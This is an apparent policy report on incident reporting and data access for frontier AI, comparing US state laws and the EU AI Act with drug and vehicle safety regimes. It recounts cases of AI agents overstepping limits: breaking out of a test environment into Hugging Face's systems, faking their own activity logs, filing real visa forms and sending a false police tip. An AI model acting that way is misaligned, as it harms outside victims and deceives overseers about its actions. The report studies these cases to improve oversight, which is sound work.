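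The rule was not written for chatbots, but it clearly covers one that forms part of a designated service, such as Grok on the social network X, where the Commission opened an investigation into Grok in January 2026. A separate chatbot is covered only if the Commission designates it. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold, and the Commission began to assess whether to designate it as a search engine. Even if it does so, OpenAI could argue that the duty covers only searches. That might exclude a conversation in which a teenager describes self-harm, because it may involve no search. A model that businesses use through their own software may never count as a platform, however many people it affects.

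| Route | What outsiders can see | Legal force | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and data for assessing catastrophic risk | Voluntary | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Selected models, training runs, tests and monitors | Contracts of limited scope | Redactions, possible delays, and other limits that vary by assessor |
| Copyright lawsuit | 20 million ChatGPT conversations without names | Court order | Use in the lawsuit only |
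| Digital Services Act | Data on systemic risks from designated services | EU law, with fines | Results must be public; raw data stay protected |

### Data the companies treat as their own

Developers treat detailed usage figures as proprietary and release them when and how they choose. Conversations are also becoming a commercial asset, as training data. In 2024 Tamkin and colleagues wrote that Anthropic did not train its models on users' conversations by default. In the autumn of 2025 the company asked consumers whether it could, with the setting that allowed training already switched on. OpenAI lists information from users among the training sources for two of its 2025 models, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

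Business customers, by contrast, usually keep the rights to their data under their contracts, so a developer can truthfully say that it has no right to share them. An overseer may then have to request the data from thousands of companies, many of which keep poor logs.

Practice is less settled for safeguard alerts, agent logs and records of internal use. No visible market has formed for them, as it did for prescription data, and the terms of access are still changing. Within weeks, METR went from working under a veto to working without one. In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues found that the industry had not yet agreed on norms for transparency, and OpenAI's answer to NPR suggests that it still has not done so for embedded assessment.

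Anthropic's redactions show that the hardest disputes are likely to be over evidence that a model is speeding up its developer's research. Unlike a report of liver failure, this evidence may show competitors how to speed up their own research. The company therefore has a commercial reason to withhold the evidence that an overseer most needs.

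## Incident reporting duties for frontier AI

Incident reporting laws oblige developers to tell a government when certain things go wrong, whereas embedded assessors see what a developer agrees to show them. The EU's duty has applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. During 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of several outside organisations. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), none of these episodes clearly met the three states' definition of an incident.

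### What the states count as an incident

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or injury.
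2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

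Under this definition, the developer of even the world's most capable model would not have to report the theft of its weights until someone died or was hurt. The death of a user who followed a chatbot's medical advice probably wouldn't count either, because it would involve neither stolen weights nor a loss of control of the model.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use nearly identical wording. The table compares the three state laws with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models.

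| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits in 2028 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| Reportable event | Critical safety incident | Same | Same | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law |
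| Reporting clock | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
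| Near misses | Only deception of the developer | Same | Same | Not covered |
| Internal use | Covered, with regular summaries of risk assessments | Same | Same | Unsettled |
| Record retention | Five years, for text removed from published safety documents | Same | Same, plus audit reports until five years after the model's deployment ends | At least five years for incident records, under the code |
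| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Same | Same | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |

The states can fine only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report. For a company just above that threshold, the maximum fine is 0.2% of revenue in California and at least 3% in the EU.

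The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois may matter less than when the reporting period begins. California's 15 days run from "discovering" an incident, and a company could argue that it discovers one only when its investigation concludes that the event qualifies. Illinois avoids this problem by starting the period when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York's law includes both starting points, joined by "or", and doesn't specify that the earlier one counts.

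None of the state laws requires a developer to keep the logs of an incident. A company that deletes agent logs after 30 days could report an incident on day 15 and have no logs to give an investigator on day 31.

Illinois also requires an annual independent audit from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Auditors get access to everything they reasonably need, but the developer can redact the report before state officials see it. The audit covers the part of the law on safety frameworks, while the duty to report incidents is in a separate part. A framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, so an auditor could check that process, but the law doesn't clearly require anyone to look for incidents the developer failed to report.

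New York can fix some of these problems without new legislation, because its office may add reporting requirements by regulation. Early choices could still last. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's law, Ziosi (2026) expects the state's initial decisions, including how to sort incident reports, to shape its management of AI risk for years.

Leaving the details until later risks leaving them unresolved for years. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, but four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

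### The European duty

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and possible ways to correct them, to the EU's AI Office. A single death counts as a serious incident if an AI system led to it directly or indirectly. The death of the user who followed a chatbot's advice might therefore be reportable in the EU but not in California.

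The Act doesn't say how many days a developer has to report an incident. The voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets limits of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach, even if nobody has come to harm. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

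The Act's definition does not mention cybersecurity breaches. Fischer and Presta report that European Commission guidelines include them, but the guidelines aren't binding. A developer whose agent breaks into another company without injuring anyone or doing serious damage can therefore argue that it has no duty to report.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left the test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

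California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The first three parts of the definition require actual harm, in most cases death or injury, so they fit this breach poorly. The fourth fits better, because METR's investigators found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. The exception for tests may not apply, since the evaluation tested hacking ability and not deception. The fourth part also requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the episode showed one. METR published its findings 16 days after the hearing, so the officials may not have known about the logs.

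The breach also changed OpenAI's position on the law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company has asked the state to strengthen it.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report at all. Fischer and Presta say this is unclear, while Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

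LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a copy of the same Institute for Law & AI article, describes two more cases. OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. It also has not said whether it told the AI Office about its agent's breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The article suggests that uncertainty about what the duty covers may be part of the reason.

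Even so, the European rule achieved more than California's in this case. OpenAI sent a report, and a regulator read it, found it inadequate and began asking questions. A cautious company may report when in doubt if its duty is uncertain and the fines are large, but it has little reason to if the threshold is clear and very high.

### What the investigators could see

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covers events from 26 June to 13 July, according to the version published by Redwood Research. It examines what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together, so the investigators evidently had records of all three. They state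 that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

This was much better access than outsiders usually get after an AI incident, but it was narrow. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, says the limited scope of such voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered.

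METR later set out what a full investigation of causes would need, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators should be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- read complete transcripts, or use the original test environments, to reconstruct what happened;
- interview staff;
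- search the training data to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training.

For a still deeper investigation, METR would like experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. The list probably shows at least some of what the team lacked. Transcripts can show what an agent did and the reasons it gave, but an investigator who cannot run the model or search its training data will struggle to explain why it behaved that way or judge whether it would do so again.

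Another problem, raised by the faked logs, is that an AI agent may be able to change the records that investigators need, unless the developer stores them where the agent cannot reach them. Drug safety inspectors do not face this problem when they compare a call handler's notes with the company's reports, because a drug cannot alter either one.

### When the clock starts

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions that its models had taken during testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two of them. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it instead. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

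In July, another model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police objected to a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the tip.

Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew anything was wrong. If the model sent the tip on 15 July, and Anthropic found it on 25 September and told the police on 5 October, the company took 72 days to detect the problem and ten to report it. If such a tip were reportable to the states, and Anthropic had told them on the same day as the police, it would have met California's 15-day deadline but missed the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois by a week. Because these deadlines run from discovery, no state would have penalised the company for the 72 days before it found the tip.

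All these reporting deadlines depend on the developer noticing an incident, so a company with poor monitoring can comply while reporting very little. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz examined 480 publicly known AI incidents in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 (5%). That figure exaggerates the problem, because incidents that companies find and fix themselves often never become public, and few of the 480 involved frontier developers' own testing. It still suggests that outsiders often notice incidents before the company does.

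*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that reporting duties should extend to companies that deploy models with published weights, because developers cannot monitor copies of those models.

Companies have also been slow to report incidents after detecting them. When OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached an Australian government site with Medicare statistics, it waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

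The state laws might not have helped these victims. They require developers to report to the state and, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, to an appropriate authority. If a model breaks into an organisation, the laws don't require its developer to tell that organisation.

### Federal guidance and demands

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report such breaches. After Anthropic's disclosures, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and act quickly to remedy any harm. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.) A few days later the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for reporting incidents to the federal government. Few companies would want to defy the White House, but it is unclear what penalty, if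 any, they would face for ignoring the demand.

In the same month, three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. An incident can meet this definition even if it affects nobody outside the organisation.

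This definition fits the events of 2026 much better than the state laws do. It covers the Hugging Face breach, and Hoefer thinks the visa applications qualify. The false police tip probably does too, since the agencies give unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example. However, if a criminal uses hidden instructions to trick an agent into misbehaving, the agencies do not treat the agent's actions as the primary cause of a control incident, because someone instructed it.

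The practices also cover near misses that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. An agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment would probably count.

Under the practices, as Hoefer summarises them, companies should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, and analyse the causes. They should also strengthen their controls before letting the agents resume, and notify affected parties and the government. The practices would address several of the gaps in the state laws, but they are voluntary. They also contain little about harm to ordinary users, because they deal mainly with agents that exceed their instructions during training and testing.

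Congress is considering three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Two of them could affect access to data. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would give the regulator bargaining power like the FDA's before it approves a drug. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, so the government would not have to rely only on what the companies chose to report.

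### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations, mostly in response to the events of the summer. The table compares them with the rules described above.

| GovAI's recommendation | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make companies report near misses | Voluntary, apart from some deception of the developer under state law |
| Include incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | State laws include them if they meet the threshold; EU scope is unsettled |
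| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Not required; METR investigated by agreement with OpenAI |
| Require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to its source | Not required |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | The EU code covers incident records; federal practices on evidence are voluntary |
| Try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly | None |
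| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | The EU asks for possible corrective measures; states will produce annual reports with anonymised incident data |

The Hugging Face breach illustrates the case for tracing agents. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but the public did not learn whose agent it was for another five days. The public might have waited much longer if OpenAI had been less willing to come forward.

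Reports of near misses would give overseers far more to learn from, because catastrophes are rare and the state definition excludes almost everything else. But developers run so many tests that if every blocked attempt to reach the internet counted as a near miss, a small state office could receive more reports than it could read, as the FDA did with medical devices. The federal practices call on companies to set criteria for scoring severity, which could separate an agent that repeatedly disabled its monitor from one that tried a forbidden web address once. The agencies say severity scoring needs more work, so mandatory reporting would probably have to start with the worst near misses.

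The states' annual reports may do little to spread lessons at first, because they will give information about incidents only in anonymised and aggregated form, and will have no incidents to include if no event meets the threshold. California's reports are due from January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's from 2029. New York's and Illinois's must also include anything else the responsible office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and any changes to the law it recommends.

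### Reports as evidence against the company

Hoefer raises a serious objection to requiring fuller reports. A candid report may state what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to prove. A company that expects its report to be used against it may have lawyers write it, and other developers will learn less from it. Matias and Zhang similarly warn that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

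The confidentiality clauses in the state laws only partly address this. They prevent the release of reports through public records requests, but they don't guarantee that a report will stay out of a lawsuit. In Illinois, one of the two recipients of these reports is the attorney general, who also brings the cases for penalties. New York's law lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, but it doesn't stop others from using the developer's report against it.

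Criminal liability may be a smaller worry for now. Fischer and Presta note that the main US computer crime law requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to show when an AI system acts on its own. But incident reports could make later cases easier to prove. If a company reported in May that its agents tended to break out of tests, and those agents hacked a hospital in August, the report would show that the company had known of the danger.

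A safe harbour could deal with much of this by barring courts from treating a prompt and honest report as an admission, while leaving them access to the logs and other underlying records. A developer would then gain little by writing a vague report, because a plaintiff could find the same facts in the logs. This would work only if developers had to keep those records. Under current state laws, a developer worried about being sued can send a short report and let its ordinary deletion schedule remove much of the remaining evidence, at least until a lawsuit or investigation obliges it to stop deleting.

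## Drug safety provisions that could apply to frontier AI

A drug company must keep its safety records for ten years and let inspectors read them, so it gains little by sending a vague report and waiting until the evidence is gone. AI incident laws impose a similar duty to report but include few of the provisions that support it in medicine. The table lists nine of those provisions, with an assessment of how well each would transfer to AI.

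| Provision in drug safety | Equivalent for frontier AI | Main change needed | Transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access as a condition of sale | Access to telemetry as a condition of using a model | Start at internal use and cover every version | Partly |
| Clock from first awareness | Clock from the first credible alert or complaint | Stop unread alerts from delaying it | Well |
| Periodic reports with usage data | Incident counts with session counts | Add the share of incidents detected | Partly |
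| Retention and inspection | Preserved logs that inspectors can trace | Keep only selected logs, for privacy | Partly |
| Named responsible person | Senior employee who answers for monitoring | Include research and internal use | Well |
| Distributed queries | Overseer's analysis run on developers' logs | Check that developers run it honestly | Partly |
| Ordered studies | Experiments on live products | Finish in weeks and follow the successor model | Partly |
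| Disclosure terms fixed before submission | Published rules on who sees which data | Delay details that would help attackers | Well |
| Direct reports from patients and doctors | Direct reports from users and business customers | Attach transcripts and version numbers | Partly |

*Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), a paper from a research workshop, finds the comparison with drugs useful but warns against taking it too far, because an AI system keeps changing and its effects depend on its setting. Measuring those effects is therefore harder but still possible, much as pharmacologists can establish that a drug works without knowing how.

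### Access before release

An AI law modelled on drug approval would make access to specified telemetry a condition of releasing a frontier model. But a model can do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so the condition would have to apply from the first internal use.

Regulators must also decide which developers a data-access mandate covers. Current thresholds depend on the computation used to train a model, such as the EU's 10²⁵ operations, and Ansari notes that none of them bases duties on how a model is used. A developer can make a smaller model more capable by letting it reason for longer or try many answers. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations might then need only 10²⁴. A training threshold can still identify the leading companies, but it will miss some capable systems.

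Developers change their models, instructions and safeguards many times a year, so requiring separate permission for every change would be impractical. But if the condition covered only the first version, the overseer would soon have access only to data about a model no longer in use. It makes more sense to apply the condition to the developer and all versions of its models, and to require each log entry to record which version, instructions and safeguards were in use.

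This works badly for models with published weights. A regulator can require tests before publication, but it can't recall copies afterwards, and anyone who modifies a copy can remove its built-in safeguards. Stein and colleagues point out that cloud companies hosting such models still process usage data, so a regulator could ask them for it. There is no central usage log for copies run on private hardware.

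### Alerts and the reporting clock

A drug company's time limit for reporting starts when the company or its contractor has four basic facts. An AI version could require an event, a model or product, an affected person or system, and an identifiable source. This would be hard to apply when the source is a monitoring program whose alert nobody has read.

If every alert started the clock, staff would have to investigate large numbers of false alarms against a deadline. But a company could gain time by leaving alerts unread if the clock started only when an employee read them. One solution is to start the clock when anyone at the company or a contractor learns the basic facts, or three days after a high-severity alert, whichever comes first. To check compliance, an inspector would need the time of each alert, the time someone first opened it and the time of any decision.

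Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, draw lessons from nine American industries and suggest that companies report severe incidents quickly and amend the report later. They also show how companies exploit loose definitions. Some states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, and companies then failed to report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%. A reporting deadline that starts only when a company "determines" that an incident occurred leaves similar room for evasion.

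### Two developers and their incident rates

AI developers could include exact session counts in their periodic reports, whereas drug companies have only estimates of use. Developers need to include these counts because a raw incident count combines three factors that *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates: how readily people report incidents, how much they use the system, and how often each use causes harm.

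Suppose Developer A reports 40 incidents in a quarter and Developer B reports 10.

| Step | Developer A | Developer B | Telemetry needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported | 40 | 10 | Incident records with dates, severity and model versions |
| Sessions | 200 million | 20 million | Usage counts that define a session in the same way |
| Reported rate per million | 0.2 | 0.5 | Both counts, for the same products and period |
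| Share of incidents detected | 80% | 20% | Results of detection tests, and each monitor's coverage and running time |
| Estimated true incidents | 50 | 50 | Reported incidents divided by the share detected |
| Estimated true rate per million | 0.25 | 2.5 | All of the above |

A's raw count is four times B's, but B's rate per session is two and a half times A's. After correction for detection, B's rate is ten times A's, so a regulator that relied on the raw count would investigate the wrong company.

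The second step is harder than it looks because developers may count usage differently. If A counts an eight-hour agent task as one session and B counts each of the 50 requests in a similar task, their rates aren't comparable. Reports should therefore give separate totals for conversations, agent tasks and tool calls, broken down by product. Customers also affect the rates, because a developer that sells mainly to security firms will see many more hacking attempts in legitimate use.

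Estimating the share of incidents detected is the hardest step, because the developer finds only the incidents its own monitor flags. Reading random sessions won't solve this, because at B's true rate, a sample of 10,000 sessions has only about a 2.5% chance of containing any incidents.

An overseer could instead plant 100 simulated incidents in each company's logs and count how many the company's monitor flags. If A's monitor flags 80 and B's flags 20, the true rates are roughly 0.18 to 0.35 per million for A and 1.2 to 5.2 for B. These are 95% confidence ranges that also allow for chance in the real counts. They don't overlap, so even this small test would be enough to show that B's rate is higher. But planted incidents cover only failures that the overseer has thought of. And a monitor that catches 80% of them while running catches only 40% overall if it was switched off for half the quarter.

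Stein and colleagues warn that reporting misuse can give a company an incentive to detect less of it, because a product looks safe when the company refuses few requests and closes few accounts. Publishing the detection rate alongside these counts would remove much of that incentive.

Deliberate misuse is also hard to measure because attackers hide their purpose, spread their work over several accounts and may choose the developer with the weakest monitor. The number of ordinary sessions is therefore a poor denominator for misuse rates. Mengesha and colleagues could not tell whether cyberattacks or deepfake scams were becoming more harmful per attempt, because attackers don't disclose their attempts and failed ones go unreported. Periodic reports therefore transfer well to AI for tracking accidents, but poorly for tracking misuse.

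The same team's main example shows how much usage data can change a conclusion. They estimated how many conversations American users had with chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and in how many of them the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
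| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The risk in each conversation fell by nearly half, which suggests that the company had improved its product, but the number of harmful responses still rose by about two-thirds. These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues estimate a 59% chance that use rose without an increase in harm per conversation and a 10% chance that both rose. In the remaining cases, the trend was too weak to classify. Mandatory reports from each developer would replace most of the guesswork.

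### Self-driving cars

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year. The mileage gives regulators a good denominator for calculating collision rates. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared these collision reports with the AI Incident Database, which collects cases mainly from the press.

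Between January 2019 and February 2025, the press-based database recorded at most four incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12, so one explains only about 1.5% of the variation in the other. The database therefore gave almost no indication of when collisions became more or less frequent.

The press-based count stayed flat from late 2020 to late 2024 while the cars drove more, so incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The decline wasn't statistically significant, but it would have been wrong to conclude from the increased driving that risk had risen.

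The federal system collects crash reports but not mileage. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analysed 1,493 crashes in which the automated system had been engaged during the preceding 30 seconds. Without mileage, that total can't show whether the cars are safe. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has asked NHTSA to require standardised mileage reports.

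The 30-second window is still a good idea for AI because it lets analysts include a crash without first deciding whether the software caused it. Drug companies must similarly report suspected reactions even when they blame something else. An AI rule could cover any serious damage to a computer system within an hour of an agent's access to it. The federal order also shows that regulators can begin before they know exactly what to ask for. NHTSA issued the order in June 2021 and its third amended version in April 2025.

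Harm is easier to track for cars than for chatbots. Miles vary less than chatbot sessions, and a crash usually leaves damage that another driver, an insurer or the police can see. If a chatbot deepens someone's delusion, the developer's monitoring may be the only way to detect it.

Abraham and colleagues contrast self-driving cars with deepfakes, which people often make with free software. Uber suspended its self-driving operations after a fatal crash in 2018, but nobody can recall deepfake software that anonymous users have copied thousands of times. The team estimates that the risk from deepfakes rose in March 2022 and stayed high for at least 43 months, although they had to measure use by how many people had bookmarked the software on GitHub. An early measure, TikTok's policy of August 2020, did seem to work. So for harms from published model weights, the platforms where the results circulate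 may be a better source of data than the original developer.

### Records and the person responsible for them

Copying the ten-year retention rule would create an archive of millions of people's private conversations, which thieves, litigants and governments would have reason to want. Ansari observes that monitoring individual queries raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring training runs.

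A narrower rule would require a developer to preserve the relevant logs for several years whenever an alert or complaint suggests an incident. The logs should include the agent's instructions, its tool calls and their results, and the model version. The developer should store them where its agents can't alter them. It could still delete most other conversations on its usual schedule.

Late complaints need separate treatment. Suppose B's agent deletes a hospital's appointment list on 1 March without triggering an alert, and the hospital works out what happened on 20 April. Under a 30-day deletion schedule, B would have deleted its record almost three weeks earlier. Keeping records of agents' actions for six months would solve this and intrude less on privacy than keeping every conversation, since a list of actions usually reveals less about a person.

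Inspectors could then work as they do at drug companies, picking complaints and alerts and checking whether each one led to a report. Their requests would be easier to defend in court if they asked for specific records and let the developer object before handing them over, given that New York City failed to obtain records of every Airbnb booking.

European law requires drug companies to name a responsible person and keep a master file, and these requirements would be much easier to adopt. At an AI developer, the responsible person would need access to records of research and internal testing as well as customer complaints. Roche's unread reports showed that appointing someone achieves little unless the information reaches them. The file would list every product, monitor and log store, so that an inspector could spot a product with no monitor.

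### Queries on company logs

An AI overseer could send distributed queries to developers, as the FDA does to Sentinel's insurers, and so study conversations without collecting them.

The question has to be precise enough for every developer to answer it in the same way. Mengesha and colleagues suggest asking how many harmful events occur in a set period among a defined group exposed to a defined opportunity for harm. In the chatbot example, an overseer could ask for the number of conversations in each calendar year in which American users sought help over suicidal thoughts and the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them.

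Because conversations are free text, a model would have to grade them. Small grading errors matter when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 1,500 of a million conversations contain the behaviour. A grader that finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag about 2,350, which overstates the total by more than half. The overseer would need people to check a sample of the flagged conversations, working inside the company if necessary, and should use the same grader at every developer. It should also leave very small groups out of the results, as Clio does.

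A larger problem is trust, because a developer would be running a query about its own product, whereas Sentinel's insurers don't make the drugs they help to study. An outside assessor with access to the company's systems could supervise the query, or the overseer could plant test records and check whether they appeared in the totals. Neither method would fill gaps in the logs, such as those left by customers with zero retention.

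### Studies after release

Many of the studies the FDA orders are unfinished after six years, by which time an AI model might be obsolete. An order to study an AI model would need a deadline of weeks, and should carry over to the next model if the developer retires the first one.

Developers can run experiments much faster than drug companies, because they can randomly assign users to two versions of a product. Suppose B is ordered to test whether a new safeguard reduces harmful replies from 33% to 25% of conversations about self-harm. With about 500 conversations in each group, B would have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level. B shouldn't weaken an existing safeguard to create the comparison.

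Changes in the rate of rare incidents are harder to detect. To detect a halving of B's true rate of 2.5 per million, each group would need about 19 million sessions, nearly as many as B handles in a quarter. If B's monitor still caught only 20% of incidents, each group would need about 94 million. The overseer should therefore order B to improve its monitor first.

Someone also has to check the monitoring, since Stein and colleagues note that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality without the right incentives. Publishing the study plan in advance would at least stop a company from changing its research question after seeing the results.

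### Reports from users and customers

AI users would probably need encouragement to report problems directly to an overseer, as patients can to the FDA. Wei and Heim cite a European poll in which 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a public authority. Application makers are likely to receive most AI complaints first, so the law should require them to pass serious ones on to both the developer and the overseer.

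Dai and colleagues argue that reports become useful when someone looks for patterns across them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to banks, which must reply, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action that came from patterns in the complaints. By contrast, reports to the American vaccine database helped researchers establish that myocarditis after Covid-19 vaccination mainly affected younger men. AI reports should likewise include basic facts about the user, the model version and, with consent, the transcript.

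These reports would also help test a developer's monitor. Suppose customers independently report 15 incidents involving B, and only three of them are among the 10 that B reported. B apparently caught 20% of incidents, so the estimated total is 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50. This estimate is very uncertain because there are so few matches. Two matches would give 75, and five would give 30. The estimate will also be too low if customers tend to report the same obvious incidents that the monitor catches.

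Direct reports would work well for surprising AI failures, such as an agent cancelling the wrong flights, but badly when users like the harmful behaviour or intend harm themselves.

### Who may see what

The US Supreme Court's *Monsanto* ruling protects a government that announces its disclosure terms before companies submit their data. Legislators can easily include such advance notice in AI laws, but they have to decide what the terms are.

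*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes two levels of disclosure. Developers would give details of training and usage only to the government. They would share information about incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities and safeguards with the government, independent experts and other developers, but developers would receive this information only if they contributed their own. This gives companies a reason to take part and keeps their most commercially valuable information from competitors.

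Without usage totals, experts would have incident counts but couldn't calculate the rate per session. Total sessions for each major product should therefore probably be public, while the more commercially sensitive breakdowns by industry or region stay confidential. When a new kind of attack is found, an overseer could publish its existence and severity immediately and withhold the method until developers have had time to fix the vulnerability.

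### Disagreements over the design

Researchers broadly agree that AI needs incident reporting, but they disagree about who should run it. Gailmard and colleagues would require reports of a narrow set of incidents, accept voluntary reports of others, and send both through existing agencies where possible. For example, a medical device failure would be reported to the FDA. They would also give honest reports legal protection.

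Wei and Heim think a single system will struggle to both learn from mistakes and punish them, because people who fear a fine won't volunteer information. American aviation separates the two by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, run its voluntary reporting system. That system has received more than two million reports since 1975. But when the railways copied it, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI developers may be just as reluctant, since they compete fiercely and most of their staff have no union to help administer such a scheme.

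That is a reason to make reports of severe events compulsory, and there is some evidence that compulsion works. One study cited by Wei and Heim found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by about 10%. They also cite research suggesting that companies afraid of lawsuits write less down, so a duty to report needs to come with a duty to keep records.

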